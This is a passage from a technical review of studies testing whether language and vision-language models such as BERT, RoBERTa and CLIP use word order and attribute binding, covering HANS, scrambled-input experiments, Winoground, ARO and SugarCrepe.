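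BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got 84% on that dataset's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic happened to be right:

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%. Three other networks, one of which ignores word order by design, scored between 1% and 11% on items where the heuristics fail. BERT's 16% on lexical overlap came from a few sentence types. It correctly answered 39% of items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the items that swapped subject and object.

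HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% right and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

### What training on counterexamples changed

BERT might have failed because it could not represent the difference between the two orders, or because training on MultiNLI had not taught it to use that difference. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs, built from the HANS templates, to the training set. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six categories of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. The network that ignores order reached only 26% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. BERT was therefore able to use word order, but the original training data had rarely required it to.

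BERT could get a perfect score on familiar templates just by learning the templates, so McCoy and colleagues retrained it several times, each time leaving out a few templates and testing it on those. It got every subject-object swap right without having trained on that template, up from zero. But it failed on some passive sentences. When all the passives among the added pairs had the answer "entailment", BERT got 0% on passives with the answer "non-entailment". When all of them had the answer "non-entailment", it got 0% on the entailed ones, which it had always answered correctly before the extra training. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, using the presence of a passive to predict the answer.

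The counterexamples also helped on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the reverse. On the non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Scrambled test sentences

HANS tests specific heuristics on artificial sentences. Scrambling can be applied to any benchmark, and it led to some striking results.

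In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more heavily pretrained version of BERT, on MultiNLI. They scrambled both sentences of each test pair in 100 ways, never leaving a word in its original place. RoBERTa got 90.6% of the original pairs right. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the right answer to at least one scrambled version.

The second figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a network guessing at random among the three possible answers would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more informative measure is how often RoBERTa got the scrambled versions right for pairs it had got right in normal order. The average was 71%, compared with 100% for a pure bag-of-words model and 33% for random guessing. RoBERTa therefore depended heavily, but not entirely, on the words alone. Scrambling also turned some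 of its wrong answers into right ones, which cannot happen with a pure bag-of-words model.

Two experts in the task scored 58% and 38% on 200 scrambled pairs, which shows that people find scrambled pairs hard. Sinha and colleagues present these scores as evidence that people do much worse than RoBERTa, but they had selected only scrambled pairs that RoBERTa got right, so its score on them was guaranteed to be 100%.

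It is also unclear how a network should respond to a meaningless sentence when it has to choose an answer. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of pairs for which it answered at least one scrambled version correctly fell from 98% to 33%, while its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. After this training, RoBERTa could thus tell scrambled sentences from normal ones.

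In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of scrambling words on GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT and two of its relatives on each task and kept only the test examples that each network answered correctly, with equal numbers of positive and negative answers. Accuracy before scrambling was therefore 100%, and chance was 50%. They then scrambled the words in one sentence of each example.

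| Task | Question | Accuracy after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 51% |
| RTE | Does one text entail the other? | 76% |
| QQP | Are these two questions duplicates? | 83% |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences mean the same? | 84% |
| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 84% |
| QNLI | Does this text answer the question? | 89% |

The networks fell to chance on the one task that tests grammar but kept most of their accuracy on the others. Swapping two nouns usually made even less difference. A network that matched "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" with the right passage also matched that passage with "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

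Pham and colleagues also looked for the cues behind these answers. In film reviews, a single word such as "thrilling" was often enough to determine the answer. For QNLI, they examined RoBERTa's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. They found that 15 of the model's 144 heads linked similar words in the question and the text, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their positions. Switching off those 15 lowered accuracy from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97%. This is stronger evidence of word matching than the scrambling results, because it identifies parts of the network that do the matching and shows that the answers depend on them.

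### Networks that ignore order, or benchmarks that do not need it

If a network gives the same answer after the words in its input are scrambled, it may be unable to use word order, or the task may not require it. For example, a review containing "thrilling" is probably positive in any order, and a person who saw only its shuffled words would also judge it positive.

Pham and colleagues found further evidence that the networks can use word order. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped, which it learned to do with about 95% accuracy, and then fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks as usual. It became much more sensitive to scrambling. On RTE, for example, its accuracy on scrambled examples fell from 81% to 64%. Yet its average accuracy on normal examples changed by no more than about one point on any task, so the added sensitivity to order was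 of little use on these benchmarks.

The correct answers in HANS, by contrast, depend on word order, and BERT got them wrong. Both readings can therefore be true. Fine-tuning on a benchmark that seldom requires word order can produce a network that seldom uses it, even if the network has information about word order.

### Pretraining on scrambled text

All these tests used networks pretrained on normal text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested how much of the benefit of pretraining depends on word order. They pretrained copies of RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia, scrambling the word order of every sentence for some copies, and then fine-tuned each copy on tasks with normal word order. For comparison, they pretrained one copy without position codes, so it had no information about word order, and another on random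 words drawn according to their frequency.

| Pretraining | MultiNLI | QNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86% | 92% | 94% |
| Scrambled sentences | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| Normal text, no position codes | 63% | 78% | 57% |
| Random words | 72% | 67% | 59% |

Scrambling word order lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks that Sinha and colleagues scored by accuracy. The small loss on PAWS is especially surprising, because the task is to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps largely because it teaches a network which words occur together.

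The fine-tuning examples were in normal order, so the networks might have learned about word order at that stage. To check, the experimenters scrambled these examples too. Accuracy dropped only slightly on QNLI and QQP but noticeably on the other tasks, with PAWS, RTE and CoLA among the most dependent on order. Some tasks therefore did require word order, and the networks had learned about it during fine-tuning.

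Pretraining on scrambled text also made the network much worse at grammar. In one test without fine-tuning, networks had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The network pretrained on normal text chose correctly 91% of the time and the one pretrained on scrambled text 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that scrambling had not removed all information about order. They trained a linear probe on a network's internal vectors for two words in a normal sentence to predict which word came first. The probe was right about 81% of the time with the network trained on normal text, 65% to 72% with the one trained on scrambled text, and 50% to 53% with the one that had no position codes.

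Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues scrambled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a longer word stayed together and in order. A network could learn from these pieces which positions are next to each other. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues scrambled the tokens themselves, a weak signal remained, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

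The probe shows that the scrambled network kept track of word positions, but the verb test suggests that it had learned little about what those positions mean in English. Harder benchmarks challenged the original conclusion more directly. On two of these tasks, scrambled pretraining again lowered performance by less than two points on average, but on others the drop was much larger. Accuracy on a set of Winograd problems fell from 73.5% to 62.9%. These problems require the network to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the topic equally well, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. On WinoGrande, a larger set of such problems from which its developers had filtered out easy cues, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

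### When order decides who did what

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) argued in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* that averaging over ordinary sentences, such as "The chef chopped the onion", hides how networks handle sentences with unexpected roles, such as "The onion chopped the chef".

Small classifiers learned to tell subjects from objects using the vectors that BERT computes for nouns in ordinary sentences. They were then tested on sentences with subject and object swapped. In the early layers, a noun's vector mostly reflected its usual role, so "onion" looked like an object wherever it stood. In the later layers, the classifiers were highly accurate on both the original and the swapped sentences. Both versions contained the same words, so the later vectors must have reflected word order. GPT-2, an early language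 model from OpenAI, gave similar results.

When Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled the words within a sentence, moving none by more than two places, the classifiers were close to chance on nouns in unusual roles. Approximate position was therefore not enough to identify these roles, which is evidence against a simple rule such as "the earlier noun is the subject".

Their experiment is strong evidence that BERT can represent word order, but it does not show that a fine-tuned BERT will use it. After training on MultiNLI, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS wrong. Both results would make sense if BERT represents word order but using it rarely improves performance on the training task.

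Using word order does help models predict missing words. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual relatives of BERT, which correctly predicted 44% and 33% of missing words in unscrambled sentences. Their accuracy fell close to zero in every language tested when the rest of the sentence was fully scrambled. Scrambling also makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the drop may not be due to the loss of order alone.

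### Newer tests and larger models

Recent tests support the original findings about fine-tuned BERT. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned networks answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although only half are entailments. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT still correctly classifies only about 10% of the lexical-overlap pairs for which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. A method that searches for shortcuts in the training data and reduces BERT's reliance on them raised this to 54% on average, with wide variation between runs, and lowered the MultiNLI score by about one point.

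It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. People usually give these models instructions instead of fine-tuning them on one benchmark, so a model won't necessarily learn the regularities of MultiNLI. Pretraining also rewards attention to word order, since the next word depends on the order of the previous ones.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for role information in BERT, GPT-2 and two larger models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive that has the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that has the same grammar but reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). If a model's vector for a sentence mainly reflected who did what, the original would be closer to the passive than to the reversed version.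 In all four models, similarity followed the grammar and did not reflect whether the roles were the same or reversed. People's similarity ratings did reflect the roles.

This result seems to conflict with that of Papadimitriou and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. Papadimitriou and colleagues examined the vectors of individual nouns and asked whether each was a subject or an object. Denning and colleagues examined vectors for whole sentences and asked who performed the action, which in a passive sentence is not the subject. They also found attention heads that reliably tracked who did what regardless of the grammar, so the models could extract the roles, although these had little effect on the overall sentence vector. Denning and colleagues deliberately left out models trained on human feedback and did not ask the models any questions, so their results do not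 show how often a chat model would confuse the lawyer with the author.

Word overlap can still mislead larger models. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) tested whether models that reason step by step through arithmetic word problems pick irrelevant statements because they share words with the question. GPT-4 picked the irrelevant statement in 21% of the ordinary problems and in 36% of those with added overlap. For GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 36% to 67%. On a set of artificial problems, however, overlap did not make either model noticeably worse. Both models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are much less capable than those of late 2026.

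*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) introduced a test of 3,543 fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, most of which have only one conventional order. Given the characters of an expression in scrambled order, large language models often explained its meaning correctly but failed to put the characters back in the right order. A model can recognize a fixed expression from its characters and recall its meaning, but the words of "The lawyer saved the author" don't show who saved whom unless they are in order. Image-caption models such as CLIP also have difficulty with word order. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) found that shuffling the words of a search query changed CLIP's results less than leaving words out.

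## Tests of image-caption matching

Matching captions to pictures can test a network's use of word order without the need for scrambled sentences. "A black dog with a white cat" and "a white dog with a black cat" contain the same words and are equally sensible, but usually only one of them fits a given picture. A network that treats captions as bags of words cannot tell which. A network also fails if it treats the picture as a collection of unconnected features, detecting a dog, a cat, something black and something white but not which animal is black. Such networks lack what researchers call attribute binding, the ability to keep track of which attribute belongs to which object.

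### How CLIP learns to match

Most of these tests use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a single vector (of 512 numbers in one common version) without access to the other input. CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. To classify a photograph, a user can compare it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and take the one with the highest score. To search a collection, a user ranks the images by their score with the query.

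OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training computes the cosine $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$, and adjusts both encoders to reduce the contrastive loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

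The first fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption for image $i$, among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine similarity matter.

Suppose a batch contains a picture of a black dog with a white cat. The other captions describe unrelated images, such as two giraffes eating grass or a fire hydrant on a sidewalk. Hardly any of them will mention all four of the concepts dog, cat, black and white. An encoder that records only which concepts are present can therefore pick the right caption with near certainty, and its loss will be close to zero.

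Word order would matter only if the batch also contained "a white dog with a black cat". An encoder that ignored order would score both captions the same, so it could give the right one a probability of at most 1/2, for a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. But if this happened to one image in 10,000, it would raise the average loss on choosing captions for images by only about 0.00007.

In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that ignoring order is a shortcut, and that the usual benchmarks cannot reveal it because they pose the same task as training, which is to find the right caption or image among thousands of mostly unrelated ones. To test this on two such benchmarks, COCO and Flickr30k, they shuffled the words of the captions, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass is horse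 the". In a separate test, they cut each image into nine patches and rearranged them. Most networks lost only a little accuracy in either test. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which a network trained on bags of words instead of captions classified images almost as well.

A close parallel in image classification is BagNet, a network that Brendel and Bethge presented in 2019. It detects small local features and makes very little use of their arrangement, yet Tran and Rossetto note that it performs surprisingly well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Patches of fur and a wet nose may be enough to identify a dog, wherever they are in the picture.

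### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can match images to captions when the words alone give almost no help. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "an old person kisses a young person" and "a young person kisses an ...". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the images.

Let $s(C, I)$ be a network's score for caption $C$ with image $I$, and let $C_0$ belong to $I_0$ and $C_1$ to $I_1$. The network earns the text score on an example if it picks the right caption for both images:

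$$s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1).$$

A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. Guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores, since each requires two correct choices between two options. To earn the group score, the model must rate both correct image-caption pairs above both incorrect ones. The four ratings can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of these meet the condition, so guessing gives one in six.

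| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Best network on that score | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |

None of the 19 networks or versions of networks did better than guessing on the image or group score. CLIP did much worse than guessing on the image score, probably in part because its vectors for the two captions are nearly the same. The image closer to one caption is then usually closer to the other too, so CLIP picks the same image for both captions and fails the example. A network that guessed at random would sometimes pick different images.

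CLIP's text score was 35% when the captions swapped objects and 23% when they swapped relations. It was 81% on a group of 26 examples that included "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", slightly above the human score of 77%. Those two captions contain different word forms, so a bag-of-words model can distinguish them.

Some Winoground examples are hard for reasons other than word order, so a low score does not only reflect how well a network handles word order. In one example, "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes a picture of a zebra. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), a later analysis found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

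### ARO and training on swapped captions

Winoground is also too small for reliable comparisons between different kinds of error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 test cases. For relations, a network chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". For attributes, it chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". In two further tests, it chooses between a caption from COCO or Flickr30k and four scrambled versions of it.

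To make word order matter in training, Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with hard negatives, which are wrong answers chosen to be difficult. They added a swapped version of each caption to the batch, such as "the horse is drinking the grass and the zebra is eating the water", along with images similar to those already in the batch. They called the resulting network NegCLIP. The first sum in the loss now runs over twice as many captions, including one with the right words in the wrong order. An encoder that ignores order therefore has a loss of at least log 2 on nearly every image, instead of on one in 10,000.

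| ARO test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

NegCLIP performed about as well as CLIP on ordinary classification and retrieval. The improvement fits the explanation that CLIP ignores order because order rarely matters in its training. BERT similarly learned to use word order once its training set included suitable counterexamples.

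CLIP is not a pure bag-of-words network, however, since it scored well above chance on both word-order tests. BLIP, which is trained to write captions as well as match them to images, scored 88% on binding attributes to objects but only 56% on relations expressed by verbs. For a picture of a horse eating grass, it gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

### Wrong captions that are recognizable without the picture

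A reader can guess that "the grass is eating the horse" is the wrong caption without seeing the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested whether text-only models could do the same with the captions from several benchmarks, including ARO. They used one model that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher score beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine out of ten tasks.

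Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a benchmark of 7,512 cases without these cues. They had ChatGPT write sensible, fluent wrong captions, and people removed any that were actually true of the image. The difference shows in captions derived from "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant":

- The older method, which swaps words by rule, produces "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant".
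- SugarCrepe has "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".

ChatGPT's captions might still be slightly less plausible than the originals, so Hsieh and colleagues balanced the dataset. For each case, they subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility score from the right caption's, and did the same with the grammar scores. They placed the cases on a grid according to these two differences. They then matched each cell with the opposite cell, where both differences have the opposite sign, and removed cases from the fuller one until the two held equal numbers. The right caption was then more plausible about as often as the wrong one, and the text-only models' accuracy fell to 50%.

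This matters most for claims of improvement. The table compares versions of CLIP on swapped captions written by the old rules and on those in SugarCrepe. The network chooses between two captions in both tests, so random guessing would score 50%.

| | Swaps made by rule | Swaps in SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 71.6% | 63.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO with swapped captions | 94.5% | 76.2% |
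| People | 100% | 99.5% |

Adding swapped captions to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on the old kind of test but by only 5 on SugarCrepe. Much of the overall improvement on SugarCrepe came from fine-tuning on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images and captions. Another version of CLIP, fine-tuned with replaced words instead of swapped ones, still reached 90% accuracy on rule-generated swaps. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that these networks had mostly learned to recognize artificial captions.

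The objection does not explain the original CLIP's poor results, because text cues can only make a benchmark easier for a network that uses them, and CLIP did badly even when they were available. It also did badly on SugarCrepe. The best of the 17 CLIP models was right 97% of the time when the wrong caption replaced an object with a different one, but no model got above 67% when the caption swapped two objects, or above 75% when it swapped two attributes. A model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 62% on swapped objects, while OpenAI's model with 151 million scored 61%. There were only 246 swapped-object cases, so such small differences mean little, but even the largest models were clearly far behind people, who scored 99%.

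In SugarCrepe, caption length can still reveal the right answer. In more than a third of its cases, the wrong caption adds an object or attribute to the right one, which usually makes it longer. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only 35 such cases in which both captions had the same length. A network that always picked the shorter caption would get most of the others right. The cases with swaps and replacements are therefore better evidence.

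Training on hard negatives can also make a network so sensitive to wording that it rejects a correct paraphrase of the right caption. Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, tried to avoid this by training without swapped captions. They hid the words for attributes and relations in a caption and trained the network to restore them using the picture. They also hid parts of the picture and trained it to restore them using the caption. On ARO's relations, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On SugarCrepe's attributes, it rose from 71% to 79%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

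### What the vectors contain

When CLIP fails to match a picture with its caption, the binding may be missing from one of the two vectors, or both vectors may contain it in forms that cosine similarity cannot compare. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*.

One set of tests used computer-generated scenes with two objects, either the simple shapes of CLEVR or animals with different attributes. For example, given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time on CLEVR and 50% to 51% on two sets of animal scenes. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

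Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes on the image vectors and the text vectors separately. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube or the sphere. On held-out scenes, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time with image vectors and 99% to 100% with text vectors, so each vector on its own contained the information about which colour belonged to which object.

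A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let $u$ be a vector for the concepts in a scene, which is the same for image and text and does not depend on the binding. Let $b$ be $+1$ for a red cube with a blue sphere and $-1$ for a blue cube with a red sphere, and let $c$ be the same for the caption. Suppose the two encoders produce

$$\text{image} = u + b\,p \quad\text{and}\quad \text{text} = u + c\,q,$$

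where $p$ and $q$ are vectors of length 1, and $u$, $p$ and $q$ are all at right angles to one another. A probe can read $b$ from the image and $c$ from the text without error. But the product of the two vectors is

$$(u + b\,p)\cdot(u + c\,q) = |u|^2,$$

whatever the values of $b$ and $c$, so the right and the wrong caption get the same score. A linear map that turns $q$ into $p$ and leaves $u$ alone changes the product to $|u|^2 + bc$, which is larger when the bindings agree.

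Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a map for the real text vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as hard negatives and leaving both encoders unchanged. On held-out scenes, matching accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% on the two animal tests. The map also made the image and text probes more similar, as expected from the example. On CLEVR, the cosine between their weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

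The probe results, however, need a higher baseline than random guessing. With eight possible colours, random guessing is right one time in eight, but a network that represents only which two colours are in a scene, and not which object has which, can be right half the time. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained new encoders only to detect which attributes were present. Probes on these supposed bag-of-words encoders still recovered the right attribute 66% of the time from images and 85% from text.

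The control encoders' training did not require them to represent binding, but some information about it evidently remained in their vectors. A probe can therefore find information that a network never learned to use. Much of what the probe found in CLIP's text encoder might be there even without CLIP's training. This weakens the case that the encoder learned to bind attributes from that training, but not the claim that the information is present or the evidence that a linear map can make it usable.

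A further experiment tested whether a single red sphere could be detected from the image encoder's output in more crowded pictures, among green spheres and red cubes. A list of concepts can't solve this task, because red, green, spheres and cubes are present whether or not there is a red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was still more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while matching the pictures with captions did no better than chance. But binding became harder to read from the vectors as scenes filled up. In CLEVR scenes with many objects, accuracy in identifying a particular object's colour fell from about 90% to about 60% with image vectors, but stayed above 80% with text vectors.

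The gains from the linear map were smaller on natural photographs. A map trained on COCO raised accuracy from 63% to 82% on ARO's relations and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, about as much as NegCLIP did, but accuracy remained well below human performance. The map also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

### A proof that CLIP cannot bind

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that CLIP's failures come from the geometry of its vectors, so no amount of training could fix them. They list conditions an ideal CLIP would have to meet and try to prove that a version that represents basic content correctly cannot also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation.

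The argument about binding has three steps. First, a picture of a cube and a sphere should match "cube" and "sphere" well and everything else badly. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that does this best, in the sense of maximizing its similarity to the two objects minus its total similarity to all others. If the vectors for all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best choice is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length 1. (Researchers call a representation linearly factored if the vector for a combination is a sum of this kind, with one vector for each part.)

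Second, making the cube red should change its vector only a little, because a red cube and a blue cube are more alike than a cube and a sphere. The change should also bring the vector closer to the text vector for "red". Kang and colleagues assume that it goes exactly in that direction:

$$\mathbf{i}(\text{red cube}) = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(\text{cube}) + p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red}),$$

where $\mathbf{i}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the image and text encoders, $\delta$ is a small number and $p$ is the size of the shift. If neither object is more typically red than the other, $p$ is the same for a red sphere. A shift of size $q$ towards "blue" works in the same way.

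Third, adding the vectors for a red cube and a blue sphere gives, apart from scaling,

$$(1-\delta)\,[\mathbf{i}(\text{cube}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{sphere})] + p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red}) + q\,\mathbf{t}(\text{blue}).$$

If an image's vector is the sum of the vectors for its colors and shapes, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the same vector as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. No method of scoring captions against that vector can tell the two pictures apart.

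If CLIP's image vectors worked this way, no probe could tell which colour belonged to the cube with more than 50% accuracy. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes did much better, so the real vectors must violate at least one of the assumptions. Kang and colleagues also conclude that re-projecting the vectors cannot help, but the linear map raised accuracy on CLEVR to 95%.

These results differ in two assumptions. One is that the vector for a scene is exactly the sum of its objects' vectors. The conditions for representing basic content don't require this. They are inequalities, for example that a picture of a cube and a sphere must match "cube" better than "cone", and a vector slightly different from the sum can also satisfy them. In the example with $u + b\,p$, a small enough second term would preserve every such inequality and still mark the binding. Kang and colleagues argue that random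 noise would not change their result, but this term is not random, because it depends systematically on the binding.

The other assumption is that "red" shifts every object's vector in the same way. If "red" shifted the vectors for a cube and a sphere in different directions, the two sums would not be equal. Smolensky's tensor products, which tie each word to its role, make the sums differ in this way.

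The proof therefore describes an idealized network, not CLIP or every network that produces one vector per input. But it may help explain why binding is fragile in CLIP. If the sum of the parts makes up most of a vector, the component that records their binding may be small. Training that hardly depends on this component does little to make the two encoders represent it in the same way.

To fix this, Kang and colleagues replace the single vector with a grid of cosines between every word of the caption and every patch of the image, and train a small convolutional network to score the grid. On a binding test based on CLEVR, where guessing gives 25%, this raised accuracy from 20% to 40%. On a test with objects in natural colours, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose from 63% to 96%. Keeping words and patches separate clearly helps, but accuracy on CLEVR is still poor.

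### Matching models in 2026

Newer work varies one thing at a time to find the causes of failure. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven models on captions with known numbers of objects, attributes and relations. For example, the caption "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room ..." has five parts: three objects, one attribute and one relation. For each part, they made a wrong caption that changed only that part, such as replacing the sofa with a chair. The model had to prefer the right caption to all five wrong ones. In a second version of the test, the model judged each part separately, choosing between short statements such as "There is a sofa in the image" and "There is a chair in the image", and had to get all five right.

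Most models did somewhat better in the second version, but they should have done much better if combining the parts were the main difficulty. On captions with all three kinds of part, six of the models scored between one and five percentage points higher. The difference was larger in some other cases, reaching 18 points for one CLIP model on captions with objects and relations. CE-CLIP, which was trained with hard negatives, did better on the whole captions.

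This comparison probably understates how much accuracy drops when parts are combined, because the five-part caption test is easier to pass by luck. A model choosing at random would pick the correct five-part caption over all five wrong ones one time in six, but it would get five separate choices right only one time in 32.

More consistently, models got worse at spotting a wrong part of a caption as the number of parts of the same kind increased. Each additional attribute lowered accuracy at spotting a wrong attribute by 2.4 to 4.1 points in every model, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent model with 8 billion parameters. Additional objects also lowered accuracy at spotting a wrong object. Adding parts of a different kind often raised accuracy, but extra relations lowered accuracy on attributes in six of the seven models, although the drop was significant in only one.

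These results do not contradict those from Winoground or SugarCrepe, because every wrong caption in this test contains a part that is absent from the image. A bag-of-words model that detected every object, attribute and relation could pass without tracking which ones belong together. The test shows that models often miss or misidentify individual parts of complicated scenes, which is a separate problem from assigning attributes to the wrong objects.

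Spatial arrangement remains hard for systems built on CLIP. Song and colleagues kept a CLIP model unchanged and trained a small scorer to assign the words of a caption to patches of the image. Each patch has limited capacity, so assigning several words to the same patch is penalized. On What'sUp, a benchmark of photographs that show the same objects in different arrangements, the original model matched both arrangements correctly in only four of 410 pairs. The scorer raised this to 17, or about 4%. On SugarCrepe as a whole, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

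The scorer used the assignment of words to patches. Song and colleagues replaced this assignment with one that kept the total weight of each word and each patch but removed the links between words and patches. Accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points on four kinds of spatial question, and by less than 3 points on questions about replaced objects, replaced attributes, swapped roles and negation.

By 2026, the best models of this type rarely mistook one object for another in a simple caption, but they still had trouble with captions with many attributes. CLIP models without special training still had difficulty with swapped objects and attributes, and even those with special training had difficulty with spatial arrangement.

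### Models that generate text

Generative vision-language models work differently. An image encoder, often CLIP's, passes its vectors to a large language model, which then writes text one token at a time. To test such a model on image-caption matching, researchers can compare the probability it gives to each caption, averaging the logarithm over the caption's $m$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens}, \text{image}).$$

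A scrambled sentence gets a low score because each word is unlikely to follow the one before it. In *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Li and Liang (2023) found that LLaVA, an early generative vision-language model, scored the correct caption above scrambled versions 98.6% of the time. LLaVA therefore lacked one of CLIP's most conspicuous errors, insensitivity to scrambled text.

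But LLaVA may not have used the picture to achieve this. When the wrong captions were fluent sentences about unrelated images, its accuracy fell by roughly a third. For a photograph of a woman in a straw hat beside a bicycle, it scored a sentence about two giraffes eating grass above the right caption. CLIP rarely makes this mistake. When the right caption was a list of the picture's contents, such as "elderly asian woman, straw-like hat, bicycle, gray car", LLaVA chose it over the unrelated sentences 27% of the time.

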